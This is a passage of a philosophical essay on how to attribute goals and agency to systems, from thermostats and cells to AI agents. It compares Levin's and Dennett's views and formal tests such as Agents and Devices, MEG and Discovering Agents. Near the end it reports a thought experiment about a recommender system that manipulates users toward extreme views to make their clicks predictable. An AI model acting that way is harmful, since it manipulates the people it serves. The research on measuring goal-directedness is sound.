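An example with invented figures shows how much work offloading can save. Suppose someone wants to keep a room at 23°C for 24 hours in winter. She can set the thermostat to 23 and leave, or she can bypass it and decide every five minutes whether the heater should be on, which means making 288 decisions.

To plan these decisions in advance, she also needs a model of how the room loses heat. Suppose the heater produces 2,000 watts and the room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. When it is 5°C outside, a room at 23°C loses 18 × 100 = 1,800 watts, so the heater has to be on 90% of the time, or about 259 of the 288 intervals. At 13°C outside, the room loses 1,000 watts and 144 intervals are enough. So she has to know the heater's output, how well the room holds heat and what the weather will do, and her plan will fail if somebody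 opens a window. She could do without the model by watching a thermometer and turning the heater on whenever it shows less than 23°C, but then she would be doing the thermostat's job by hand.

The dial is better in every respect. Still, we have compared two ways of *acting* on the room, not two *models* of the thermostat. An electrician who thinks of the dial only as something that shifts a metal strip also turns it once and saves the same 287 decisions. The saving shows that the room contains a self-correcting device that a person can reset, but not that thinking of the device as having a goal helped anyone find the dial.

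### What goes into the ratio

The dial takes less effort and less knowledge than the 288 decisions, so it ranks higher however we weigh effort against knowledge. When one method takes less effort but more knowledge, the ranking depends on how we weigh them, and Levin doesn't say how many hours of work equal one fact about the system.

Levin also doesn't separate the effort an investigator makes once from the effort she repeats for each case. Suppose training takes 20 hours per pigeon, while a neural interface would take 100,000 hours to develop and then one hour per pigeon. Training would take less total time for up to 5,263 pigeons, and the interface would take less for any larger number. But how much a pigeon resembles a clock doesn't depend on how many pigeons the investigator has. Anyone using the test therefore has to state the number of cases or count development time separately.

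*Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026) describes the ratio a little differently, as the information and effort someone invests versus the results she obtains. The word "information" suggests we could count bits. Choosing one of 40 settings on a dial takes about 5.3 bits (log₂ 40), while specifying 288 on-or-off decisions takes up to 288. But this measures only the instruction she sends and leaves out what she had to learn to choose it, which could have taken decades of research even for a one-bit signal.

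Levin accepts that a system's agency depends on the observer, a result that Dennett called intolerable. On the Levin Lab page, he writes that "Cognitive claims are just engineering protocol claims", meaning that anyone who attributes a level of cognition to a system is offering a list of good ways to manage it. He adds that someone who judges a system's intelligence is in effect taking an IQ test herself.

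If a gene network's agency depends on what a particular observer can do with it, an observer who can't think of any way to train it hasn't made a mistake. This makes it harder for Levin to say that anyone has underestimated a system. He needs a fact that the observer has got wrong, and the best candidate is how much she would gain from each method if she tried it with a stated set of tools and starting knowledge. That gain still varies with the tools, but it doesn't depend on her opinion. This is close to Dennett's own answer, that how well the intentional stance would work is an objective fact.

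The best method also depends on the desired outcome. Rewards will teach a pigeon to sort videos, but someone who wants to mend its broken wing needs to know anatomy. The pigeon is therefore in class C for training but close to class A for surgery. Levin accepts that this applies to people too, and says on the Levin Lab page that whether a human being is a machine depends on the observer and the interaction. He also says that the aim shifts towards the human end of the axis, from control to a relationship in which each side can change the other's mind. The benefits would then include changes in the investigator, which are even harder to put into a ratio.

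To give each system a single place on the axis, we need a rule for combining these results. The Levin Lab page contains two, in consecutive sentences. One defines a system's level of cognition as the highest level that it is helpful to attribute, and the other as the level in the most efficient model. The two rules can give different answers. It may help a child to suppose that the thermostat believes the room is cold, so by the first rule it has beliefs. But it is just as useful to say that the thermostat turns the heater on when the temperature falls below the number on the dial. This description attributes less, so the second rule gives no reason to add the beliefs.

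### From prediction to "pre-invention"

On his laboratory's page, Levin goes further than the ratio. He says that we can choose between ways of thinking by the discoveries and new abilities they produce: "Not just pre-diction (of existing systems) but 'pre-invention'". He also writes that terms such as "agency" should be useful for making testable predictions and, "more importantly, driving new experiments and discoveries". TAME names prediction and control together, but here he ranks discovery above prediction.

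Levin's laboratory often intervenes on ion channels, the proteins that let charged particles pass through a cell's membrane, so a critic might object that it is still working from the bottom up. Levin compares this objection to describing computer programming as a series of key presses, which is accurate but doesn't help anyone write a program. He says that once someone has found an intervention, others can always describe it as a chain of physical events, but inferring a new one "requires that you understand the higher-level dynamic".

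Levin's best illustration is the Game of Life. He points out that a person who saw only cells could predict everything that happens, but would have no concept of a *glider*, a small travelling shape, and so wouldn't think of building a computer out of streams of gliders.

The glider illustration shows that perfect prediction doesn't guarantee useful ideas. But gliders have no goals, and the builder doesn't need to suppose that they do. In another of Levin's examples, physicists who tried to track every molecule of a gas might have missed thermodynamics. Temperature and pressure are higher-level concepts, but they don't describe goals either. Both examples give investigators good reason to look beyond the smallest parts of a system, but not to expect goals at a higher level.

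In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) defend goal-level explanations more cautiously. They say these explanations can be shorter than step-by-step ones, take less computation, and help people form hypotheses about how something might work. They also warn that such explanations may leave things out.

### Who deserves credit for a discovery

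Levin says on the Levin Lab page that over about thirty years his group has done novel experiments because "other competing views did not suggest those experiments". Levin and Resnik add that explaining a discovery afterwards in terms of molecular biology is different from having the approach that led to it. That is fair, because almost any step looks obvious once somebody has taken it. But even if other views didn't suggest these experiments, they might have done so given the same time, money and interest in the problem.

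The same difficulty applies to the tenant who cooled her room with a lamp, since an electrician could have had the idea just as quickly. This is the problem of *comparative credit*. A list of discoveries can't solve it because it doesn't show what people would have thought of with a different model.

How much a goal-level model must add is debatable. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda proposes that an adequate account of agency should show that agency is indispensable to explanation. Levin asks for less. He concedes that biologists wouldn't need his approach if the standard tools of complexity science were the best way to predict, control and engineer living systems, but he claims that his approach provides additional control and discovery. Levin's standard is more sensible for an engineering test. The tenant's trick doesn't strictly require a goal-level model, but the model is still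 useful if it saves her a week of learning how thermostats work.

Levin and Resnik suggest two signs of a good approach. One is its fecundity, or how many discoveries it leads to, which they say takes decades to recognize. The other is how efficiently it lets people control a system, which becomes clear much sooner. But efficient control doesn't settle who deserves credit. Once somebody has found the dial or the lamp, everyone can use it equally easily, whichever model they prefer. The dispute is about how much effort it takes to find it, which the finished intervention no longer shows.

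By Levin's ratio, the effort of finding an intervention should also include failed experiments, though people rarely count them when they list what an approach has achieved. Suppose a goal-level model leads to 100 experiments, of which three succeed, while a mechanism-level model leads to ten, of which two succeed. The goal-level model has produced more discoveries, but each took about 33 experiments, compared with five for the mechanism-level model.

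Even a false model can suggest something that works. A tenant who believes that a spirit in the thermostat falls asleep when it sees a bright light might also put a lamp next to it, and her room would cool too. To find out whose model explains the cooling, we can replace the lamp with a hot-water bottle, which gives off heat but no light, and then with a bright light that gives off almost no heat. If the thermostat responds to misleading information about temperature, the bottle will work and the cool light won't. We need predictions to judge the invention here, which is a good reason for Levin to keep prediction in his test.

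Some biologists doubt that talk of agency has led to any discoveries that need explaining in this way. In *Biological agency*, subtitled "a concept without a research program", DiFrisco and Gawne argue that current biology doesn't support the agency perspective. They criticize the claim that physiology, development and natural selection can't explain agency. Ball replies in *A response to 'Biological agency'* that their target is too broad. DiFrisco and Gawne's criticism largely doesn't apply to Levin and Resnik, who say they don't expect any result to conflict with molecular biology. The subtitle is a more serious challenge to them, since they want people to judge their approach by the research it produces.

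A fair comparison would give two groups the same budget and the same data about an unfamiliar system. One group would use a goal-level model, and the other would use the best model that mentions no goals, whether it describes parts or something larger, like a glider. Before anyone knew the results, each group would write down the interventions it wanted to try and why it expected them to work. Someone else would then test both lists and count the successes, failures and hours spent. Where this isn't possible, old grant applications and laboratory notebooks are the next best evidence, because they can show what an investigator expected, and why, before she saw the result.

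## What Levin and Dennett wrote and said together

Levin and Dennett were colleagues at Tufts University. If they disagreed about what goal-level models are for, we would expect to see it in their joint work. In *Cognition all the way down*, an essay for the online magazine Aeon, Levin and Dennett (2020) urge biologists to treat cells and tissues as "agents with agendas". Some of their reasons concern prediction and explanation, and others concern control.

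### A straitjacket for biologists

According to Levin and Dennett, biologists like to see themselves as behaviourists who explain and predict what proteins, cells and animals do from the smaller parts inside them. More than fifty years ago, cognitive scientists gave up behaviourism and began to write about goals, expectations and beliefs. Biologists accepted such language for people and some animals. For anything without a brain, they allowed it only as metaphor, so they did not think an antibody literally seeks anything.

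Levin and Dennett think this caution has gone too far and keeps biologists from "the most promising hypotheses". They compare it with behaviourism, which kept psychologists from explaining people's actions by their hopes and fears. They also cite cybernetics, the study of feedback and control that grew rapidly in the 1940s and 1950s, as proof that engineers can study purposeful machines without mysticism.

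These arguments concern explanation. The comparison with psychology is weaker than it looks, because nearly everyone already agreed that people have hopes and fears, whereas sceptics dispute that cells have goals.

Levin and Dennett also grant in the essay that thinking of cells *as if* they were agents has often led to insights. This concession is awkward because a biologist who keeps the "as if" can make the same predictions and try the same experiments as one who drops it, so neither the predictive nor the intervention criterion gives her a reason to drop it. *The beginnings of purpose* (2020), a blog post about the essay, reports their answer that worrying about the metaphor holds back higher-level theories. That is a claim about biologists' habits, and it may well be true, since someone who regards a goal as a figure of speech is probably less likely to look for it.

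Their most direct appeal to prediction, as the same post summarizes it, is that physics predicts an electron's behavior fairly well but is much less useful for predicting a mouse's. Levin's example of a mouse on a hill makes the same point, and the argument has the same gap as Dennett's comparisons with physics. Biologists usually predict cells from biochemistry rather than physics, so a goal-level model would have to do better than biochemistry.

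### The size of a goal

Mind Matters' *Are Our Minds Just an Extension of the Minds of Our Cells?* (2020), a hostile commentary, quotes the essay at length on how agents differ. Levin and Dennett put all agents on a continuum and compare them by the scale of their goals, regardless of what the agents are made of or how they came about. They reject the idea that people have real goals and everything else has only metaphorical ones. A single cell's goals are about the size of the cell, and it can remember and anticipate little. Tissues, brains, animals and anthills can work towards bigger goals, and small agents can combine into a network that pursues a larger goal than any of them has alone. Levin and Dennett don't claim that these simpler agents are conscious.

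We can use the scale of goals to rank agents whose goals we already know, but not to find out whether something has a goal or how to change it. Ranking by physical size alone would also give odd results, because a thermostat in a cathedral regulates far more air than one in a cupboard but is no more sophisticated. Memory and anticipation therefore have to count as well, and a simple thermostat has neither.

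### Cells as bricks

*Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020), a news digest, summarizes the essay's argument from control, which is about growing organs. Cells can "decide" where to go, what signals to release and what other cells to stick to. Bioengineers who ignore this will fail when they try to micromanage cells into forming working organs, and they won't know which genes to edit when they make organs for transplant. Levin and Dennett say that treating cells like "dumb bricks" is like playing a game with one's hands tied.

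Nobody will build a kidney by placing every cell, but leaving that work to the cells doesn't require an opinion about what they want. A gardener who grows a rose from a cutting relies on cells in the same way. The claim about genes is more interesting because it implies that biologists could use a goal-level model to find particular edits they would otherwise miss.

Mind Matters also quotes a fantasy that the two men use to contrast the machines people design with those that natural selection produced. Someone buys a model car that arrives as hundreds of unlabelled parts. The only instructions, on a slip of paper, are to put everything in a kettle of water, heat it to a low boil and stir. The water knocks the parts about, tabs slide into their slots, nuts spin onto bolts, and a few hours later the buyer has a working car.

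The buyer controls a complicated process while knowing very little about it, as in the offloading that Levin recommends. But the slip of paper works only for the car she ordered. If she wanted a van, she would have to find out whether something in the box records the finished shape, which she could then alter, or whether the shape just results from which parts happen to fit together. She can leave work to competent parts even if no goal is stored, but she can't edit a goal unless one is.

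The argument about the mouse thus rests on prediction, and the one about organs rests on control. The complaint about the straitjacket could support either criterion, since a promising hypothesis may lead to an explanation or to a treatment. The essay doesn't settle which model to prefer when one predicts better and another gives more control.

### Tricking a system into a mistake

Levin and Dennett said more about experiments in an interview with the writer Melanie Challenger, which has the same title as their essay, *Cognition all the way down*. When she asked what agency looks like in a cell, Dennett said that to find out how a system works, an investigator should put it under strain, move things around and see how she can get it to make a mistake. Unlike a stone, a system that can make mistakes must be using information, and its mistakes help to show what that information is. Dennett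 recommended trying to induce a false belief, such as one that the system can't correct, and seeing whether it then does something strange. He called this "behaviourism on steroids", because the investigator still observes behaviour but predicts it from the information she attributes to the system.

The lamp next to the thermostat is a test of this kind. Normally the air around the sensor is about as warm as the rest of the room, so nobody can tell by watching which of the two the thermostat responds to. The lamp makes the two temperatures differ. If the heater stays off while the room gets cold, the thermostat is probably responding to the air around its sensor. A broken switch could also keep the heater off, so the investigator should then take the lamp away. If the heater comes on again, the switch works and the lamp's heat had kept the heater off.

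We call this a mistake because we know the thermostat is supposed to heat the room. Someone who had never seen one could conclude that its goal is to keep the air around its sensor warm, and that it did so perfectly with the lamp's help. An investigator studying an unfamiliar piece of tissue is in the same position. She has to guess the goal before she can count anything as a mistake, and then test the guess by trying other changes.

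Dennett says that asking what a system knows helps to form a preliminary picture of its mechanism, and that "in the end, we want to get to mechanism." He still seems to think the goal-level model would be useful once we had a wiring diagram, as *Real Patterns* would lead one to expect. He tells Challenger that nobody will make sense of a machine with trillions of moving parts by going through it part by part, and that we have to find higher levels at which to understand it. Levin remarks that when biologists ask for a reductionist explanation, they usually want biochemistry, not "quantum foam". He considers stopping at biochemistry a choice that no science forces on them.

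Levin and Watson (2025) observe in *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down* that many of the things cells achieve together seem unlike the behaviour of machines, even though biochemical, biophysical and bioelectrical events implement them. If this is right, finding the mechanism behind a goal doesn't show that the goal-level model was wrong. But a model of the mechanism may give better predictions or more control, which would make the goal-level model less useful.

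### What Levin wants from the trick

Levin also wants to trick living systems, but to make them do something useful. He tells Challenger that much of his work for regenerative medicine consists of getting a system to do what it otherwise wouldn't, by manipulating "the information that the system has" rather than its lowest-level parts. When she asks about a future machine for editing intentions, he says his group can already do something like it. They have made flatworm fragments regrow with two heads, although they don't know how to build a two-headed worm. Levin says the cells know how, and an experimenter only has to convince them that they should build one.

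Dennett would use the lamp to learn what the thermostat senses, and his experiment could succeed even if the room ended up at a temperature nobody liked. The tenant wants a cooler room and may not care why the lamp works. Levin wants both understanding and control. He says that biologists have to find out which mechanisms take measurements, store memories and make decisions, and that this understanding lets them control growth "at the appropriate level". He also defends talking about what groups of cells know, arguing that it leads to specific predictions that experiments can test.

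So Levin also needs some knowledge of mechanism, but only enough to find the goal and rewrite it. Dennett, who wants to understand the system, would presumably regard the work as unfinished at that point, but nobody in the conversation asks which of them is right about where to stop.

One of Levin's examples suggests that a goal-level model isn't always necessary for this sort of control. He says that a bacterium living on flatworms has evolved to manipulate the system that determines where heads grow, and that worms with too many of these bacteria can end up with several heads. The bacterium presumably has no model of the worm. But natural selection had a very long time to produce this ability, and a model may still save an investigator time.

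A commenter on *The beginnings of purpose* complained that Levin and Dennett never define "goal". In his answers to Challenger, Levin says an outcome is a goal, and not just what happens as time passes, if the system can still reach it despite deformations and other problems along the way. He cites tadpoles with scrambled faces that still became largely normal frogs. On this definition, showing that a system has a goal requires a diagnostic perturbation, or an accident that tests the system in the same way. The marble in the bowl passes an easy version of the test, so someone still has to specify how many kinds of obstacle a system must overcome.

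Experiments matter even more for the synthetic organisms that Levin's group made from frog skin. Dennett's predictor usually infers a system's goals from what it was designed or evolved to do. But according to Levin, these organisms have behaviours of their own that evolution never selected for. A predictor therefore has to discover their goals by experiment before using them to predict what the organisms will do.

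### Search efficiency

Levin later tried to measure this kind of competence. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, a 2025 paper, treat intelligence as efficient search. They define a problem by the states a system can be in, the moves it can make, the moves that are physically impossible, a way of scoring the states, and how far ahead the system can look. They then compare the system with a blind search, which chooses at random among the same possible moves:

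K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

Each τ is the average amount of a resource, such as energy, used to reach a goal state. A system that does no better than chance scores 0, one ten times more efficient than chance scores 1, and one a hundred times more efficient scores 2.

One of Chis-Ciure and Levin's examples is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which follows a chemical signal to food about ten cell lengths, or 100 micrometres, away. An amoeba that wanders at random has a motility coefficient D of 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. They estimate the time it would take to cover a distance L as L²/D, which gives 250 to 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, for 100 micrometres. They estimate that an amoeba following the signal takes 100 seconds. Following the signal is therefore 150 to 200 times as efficient as blind search, and K is between 2.2 and 2.3.

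This calculation uses time, while the definition uses a cost such as energy, but the result is the same if crawling has the same cost per second in both cases. Chis-Ciure and Levin point out that another common formula, L²/2D, would halve the blind time and lower K to about 1.9 or 2. The 100-second figure may be a bigger problem, because they also say that the amoeba puts out a protrusion of about 3 micrometres roughly every 15 seconds. If each protrusion moves it forward by that length, the trip takes about 500 seconds, and the amoeba is only 30 to 40 times as efficient as chance.

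Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that the choice of blind search can matter far more than any of this. They give flatworms that adapt to a toxic barium salt a K of about 21, assuming that a blind search would have to try every possible set of ten genes out of 2,700. If a million of those sets would have worked, the blind search would be about a million times shorter and K would be about 15.

K compares the amoeba with a random walker, though nobody seriously proposes that an amoeba following a signal moves at random. K doesn't measure how well a goal-level model predicts the amoeba's path, so it would be the same whether a mechanism-level model of the amoeba's receptors and protrusions predicted better or worse.

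To calculate K, we also have to decide beforehand what the goal is and which moves are possible. Suppose a marble rolls 100 short steps down a groove. A random walker starting at the top, with a wall behind it, would need 100² = 10,000 steps on average to reach the bottom, so the marble's K is log₁₀(10,000/100) = 2, nearly as high as the amoeba's. Chis-Ciure and Levin could answer that a marble released at rest can't roll uphill, so a fair blind search would exclude uphill steps and K would be 0. That seems right, but K then depends heavily on a judgement about what the system could have done instead.

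They don't offer K as a replacement for either criterion. They write that whether psychological concepts belong in a new field depends on their success in "prediction, control, and fecundity for driving new discoveries", and they again don't rank the three.

K may be more useful to someone who wants to intervene. If the cells search efficiently, she could save a lot of work by giving them a new goal and letting them find the way to it. Chis-Ciure and Levin hope their approach will help people develop medical interventions of this kind. But she can't learn from K whether she can change the goal, or how. For example, a thermostat has the same K whether or not its dial is locked.

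## Formal tests of agency from observed behaviour and from experiments

K takes a system's goal as given, but researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science have also tried to infer from behaviour whether a system has a goal at all. Some turn Dennett's predictive test into a formula and apply it to the system's observed behaviour. Others think this can't be enough, because a system may have acted exactly as an agent would and still not change its behaviour if its actions stopped working.

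### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, consider a system that receives an input and returns an output at every step. An observer can describe it as a *device*, a rule that turns inputs directly into outputs, or as an *agent*, which works out the outputs that best serve some goal and makes occasional mistakes. Both descriptions are always available, so the observer calculates how probable each makes the behaviour she has seen.

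She starts with a list of possible devices and gives each device d a prior weight w_d. If x is the sequence of inputs and y the sequence of outputs, the devices together predict y with probability

M_d = Σ_d w_d · P(y | x, d)

She then does the same for a list of possible goals u:

M_g = Σ_u w_u · P(y | x, u)

If she thought at the outset that an agent and a device were equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

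P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

To find P(y | x, u), she works out the best action for goal u in each situation. She assumes the system takes that action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the other actions at random. She doesn't need to know how competent the system is, because she averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The devices on their list react only to what is directly in front of the triangle and to the direction of its last move. The agents' goal is to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description made its moves about 940 times as probable as the device description did. In another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough.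 Its moves still favoured the agent description by nearly 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was so hard to reach by simple reactions. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, its moves strongly favoured the device description.

These results depend heavily on the two lists. In one run the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If every agent on the list keeps the same goal throughout, the odds favour the device description by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals now and then, the odds favoured the agent description by about 700 trillion to one. The result for the run along the walls also depends on the lists, because the only goals listed were balloons. Orseau and colleagues mention that the triangle could be described as wanting to avoid walls.

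An observer using the formula also can't reject both descriptions. After 100 random moves, she would be 92% sure that the triangle was a device. But someone who gave each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 would have predicted those moves better than she could with either description.

Still, Orseau and colleagues compare the goal-level model with one without goals, the same comparison that excluded Dennett's lectern. They discuss three of Dennett's examples informally. They class a falling stone as a device, because someone who says it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is "on the knife edge", because the two descriptions are about equally simple. For the game-playing computer, they use the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which can play well by reacting to the board without searching ahead. A mechanical description of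 this network would mostly be a long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short.

Applying the idea beyond the grid requires a rule for how heavily to penalise each description. Orseau and colleagues first suggest giving a description of ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^−ℓ. But a device description can include a fixed-length program that plans towards goals, so describing an agent as a device adds at most that fixed length, however long the observer watches. They also consider penalising computing time. This creates the opposite risk, that everything may start to look like an agent, because the planning in agent descriptions is not penalised. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on long descriptions of goals, but the size of that penalty is a matter of choice.

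They tested the method only in small grids. Xu and Rivera (2024) point this out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* and report experiments in more complex environments.

### How much better than chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) leave out the device and compare the goal-level model with random guessing. They call their measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG).

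Suppose we suspect that a system makes its decisions D in order to increase some utility U. A system might be good or bad at this, so we consider every level of average utility it could reach. For each level, we take the most random policy that reaches it. We choose the most random one so that we assume nothing about the system except how well it does. From this set of policies, we pick the one that best predicts what the system actually does, and subtract the score of a random guess:

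MEG = max over π_m of E[ Σ_D ( log π_m(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

Here π_m is one of the model policies, E is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and n_D is the number of options at decision D. For a single decision, the model policy chooses option d with probability proportional to exp(β · expected utility of d). It chooses at random when β is 0, and chooses the best option more reliably as β increases.

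MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can tell whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The best-fitting β is ln 2, or about 0.69, which makes the model mouse go towards the cheese 80% of the time too. In bits, the score is

0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 1 = 0.28

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because it is unlikely to miss every time by accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score, but for simplicity they don't.

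MEG is always zero for a utility that the system can't affect. The wall thermometer in the winter's log therefore scores zero for turning on the heater, even though its reading predicted the heater perfectly. Nobody could have learned this from the log. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG can't be computed purely from observational data, because it requires being able to run different policies in the environment and observe the results. So even this measure of predictive fit requires some experiments, though on the system's surroundings and not necessarily on the system itself.

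In one of their experiments, a simulated agent had to reach a goal at the edge of a windy grid without falling off a cliff. When they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to three, the score of the best policy fell from 37.8 to 16.8 (in natural-log units, about 1.44 bits each). When many policies succeed, success is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing the goal. With four squares, the score rose slightly to 18.9. When they instead had the computer search for the goal that best fitted the policy, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if it had the narrower goal of reaching only those squares.

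MEG's main weakness as a version of the predictive criterion is that its baseline, random guessing, is so easy to beat. A perfect thermostat scores a full bit for every decision to turn the heater on or off, although the simple rule about the dial predicts those decisions just as well. The score also depends on what else we think a system could have done. A lectern that can only stay where it is has one option and scores log 1 = 0. If we say it could have walked out but chose to stay, it scores a full bit.

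### A goal for every behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, doubt that anyone can separate agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues propose, even in principle. They assume that an outside observer could know, at most, how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The observer may then credit the system with any goal and any beliefs about its surroundings, true or false, that would make this behaviour the best possible.

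McGregor and colleagues prove that for every deterministic system there is a goal and a set of beliefs for which its behaviour is uniquely optimal. Suppose the system's goal is to get at least one reward. It has a 3/4 chance of a reward at each step, but rewards stop for ever after the first step at which it deviates from its actual behaviour. If it never deviates, it is certain to get a reward eventually. If it deviates at the first step, it has a 1/4 chance of never getting one. If it first deviates at the third step, that chance is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. Every deviation carries some risk, so only the system's actual behaviour is optimal.

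In such a world, a rock that lies still is a perfectly rational agent. This is like the lectern example, but McGregor and colleagues have shown how to describe anything deterministic in the same way.

The theorem rules out any special way of behaving that only agents are capable of. It is a weaker objection to comparing the lengths of explanations. Describing the tailor-made world takes as long as describing the behaviour, so mentioning a goal doesn't make the observer's description any shorter. McGregor and colleagues make a similar concession in a companion paper for cognitive scientists. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, suspect that such explanations will rarely if ever be fruitful, and say that they can't yet tell which ascriptions are better than others. But the theorem creates a difficulty for Orseau and colleagues, whose observer begins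 with one list of agents and another of devices. She has to decide which goals are natural enough to include, and she can't decide that from the behaviour alone.

MacDermott and colleagues rule out tailor-made goals by not allowing a system's goal to refer to the system's own actions. Otherwise, any deterministic system would get the highest possible score for the goal of doing whatever it does. Here too, someone has to choose which variables the goal may refer to.

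McGregor and colleagues suspect that the answer lies in the limits on what real agents can remember and compute. They give the example of a driver on a motorway with identical exits who wants to leave at the second one but can't remember whether he has passed any. If he always turns off, he leaves at the first exit, and if he never does, he stays on the motorway. His best policy is to turn off with probability 1/2 at each exit, which gives him a 1/4 chance of success. A driver who could remember would have no reason to choose at random. What an observer can infer about a system's goals from its behaviour therefore depends on what the system can remember, and the observer may have to look inside the system to find that out.

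### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, defines agents as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions affected the world differently. This excludes systems whose behaviour is optimal only by accident. Their example is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water as well as if that were its purpose, but in a wider pipe it would let water past and do nothing about it. By contrast, a firm that has set its price to maximize profit would probably change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

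Their main example is another mouse, which starts in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it sometimes slides the other way. The cheese is on the left or the right. A single trial can be described with three variables: the mouse's choice, the square it ends up on, and whether it gets the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues then give each of these variables a *mechanism variable*, which determines how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism variable for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. For the square, it is the probability p that the mouse ends up where it meant to go, and for getting the cheese, it is the probability q that the cheese is on the right. Moving the mouse to the left-hand square by hand changes the outcome of one trial, whereas scattering sand on the ice changes p, which affects every later trial.

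The mouse can adapt to the sand only if it can find out about it. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse on the grid repeatedly, so that it can learn from earlier trials, and recording its decision rule only once the rule has stopped changing. This may take many trials, because with the numbers they use, even the better choice fails 30% of the time, so the mouse can learn very little from a single failure.

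To find out which variables affect which, the experimenter holds all but two fixed, changes one of those two, and sees whether the other changes. With three ordinary variables and three mechanism variables, she has 30 ordered pairs to check, each under many settings of the other four. If the decision rule changes when q changes, she does two further experiments.

- She arranges things so that the mouse's choice has no effect on where it ends up. If its decision rule still changes with q, it can't be changing in order to get the cheese.
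- She makes the chance of getting cheese the same on both sides, wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse now ignores changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

Kenton and colleagues can work out from the results which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove that their procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions. Two of these are hard to satisfy with a real animal, namely that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any way. They also assume that only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects. So the theorem shows that the procedure will find the agents if nothing else adapts as they do, but it can't show that whatever adapts in this way is an agent.

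With weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds decisions if the changes are large enough to make a different policy best and the system can respond to them. But it may also identify things that aren't decisions. If a person and a robot have exactly the same goal, it counts them as one agent.

Kenton and colleagues also use the procedure in thought experiments, including one about a system that recommends online content. The system might push people towards extreme views because their clicks are then easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would gain nothing by changing the real user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues imagine that people start to react differently to recommendations. If the engineers had built the user model from past clicks, the model would change too, and so would the policy the system learned.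 The system would therefore be adapting to how its recommendations influence people, which the diagram in the earlier proposal didn't show.

MacDermott and colleagues, who say that *Discovering Agents* inspired their work, object that it doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. Their mouse example has the same causal structure as Kenton and colleagues' example, but the procedure finds no agent if nobody labels any variables as mechanisms. This is a problem for an algorithm that takes a diagram as its input, but less of one for an experimenter who permanently moves the cheese and watches whether the mouse learns, because she doesn't need to label anything. MacDermott and colleagues also object that the procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer, whereas on Dennett's view agency comes in degrees.

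### The mouse and a clockwork copy

In Kenton and colleagues' example, p is 0.75 and q is 0.9. The mouse can get the cheese by going where it meant to go or by sliding the other way, so its chances are

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

The mouse learns to go right every time. Suppose someone builds a clockwork mouse that always goes right because its wheels can't do anything else. As long as nobody changes anything, the two behave identically, so any score based on that behaviour must be the same for both, and MEG gives each of them 1 bit.

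Orseau and colleagues' formula gives an even less useful result. With two options and only one kind of situation, the device and agent descriptions both give T moves to the right a probability of 1/(T + 1), so the observer would remain 50% sure that she was watching an agent, however long she watched. This supports Kenton and colleagues' complaint that the method fails in simple settings, where there is too little behaviour to compress.

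The experimenter now changes q to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left:

- going right: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30
- going left: 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.70

After some trials, the real mouse switches to going left while the clockwork mouse keeps going right, so only the real mouse is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition.

Their predictive scores now differ too, if we calculate them sensibly. The real mouse still scores 1 bit. The clockwork mouse also scores 1 bit on the simple version of MEG, because it now makes the worse choice every time, but it scores −1 if we count avoiding the cheese as negative. We could also score the old goal-level model. Suppose it says that the mouse wants cheese and makes the better choice 99% of the time. Before the change, it beat random guessing by 0.99 bits per move for both mice. It still does for the real mouse, but for the clockwork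 mouse it now scores log₂ 0.01 + 1 = −5.6 bits per move, far worse than guessing.

We can also apply Orseau and colleagues' formula to ten moves from before the change and ten from after the real mouse has learned. We assume that the agents on the list want either to get the cheese or to avoid it, and that the devices get no sign of the change. The agent description then gives the real mouse's moves a probability of 1/21, while the device description spreads the same 1/21 over all 184,756 possible arrangements of ten rights and ten lefts. So the odds are 184,756 to 1 that the real mouse is an agent, and the same that the clockwork mouse is a device.

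The same formula that failed to distinguish the mice now separates them almost perfectly. Much of the disagreement between the predictive tests and *Discovering Agents* is therefore about which data to collect. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest that calculating MEG on data from interventions might fix its main drawback, though they leave this for future work.

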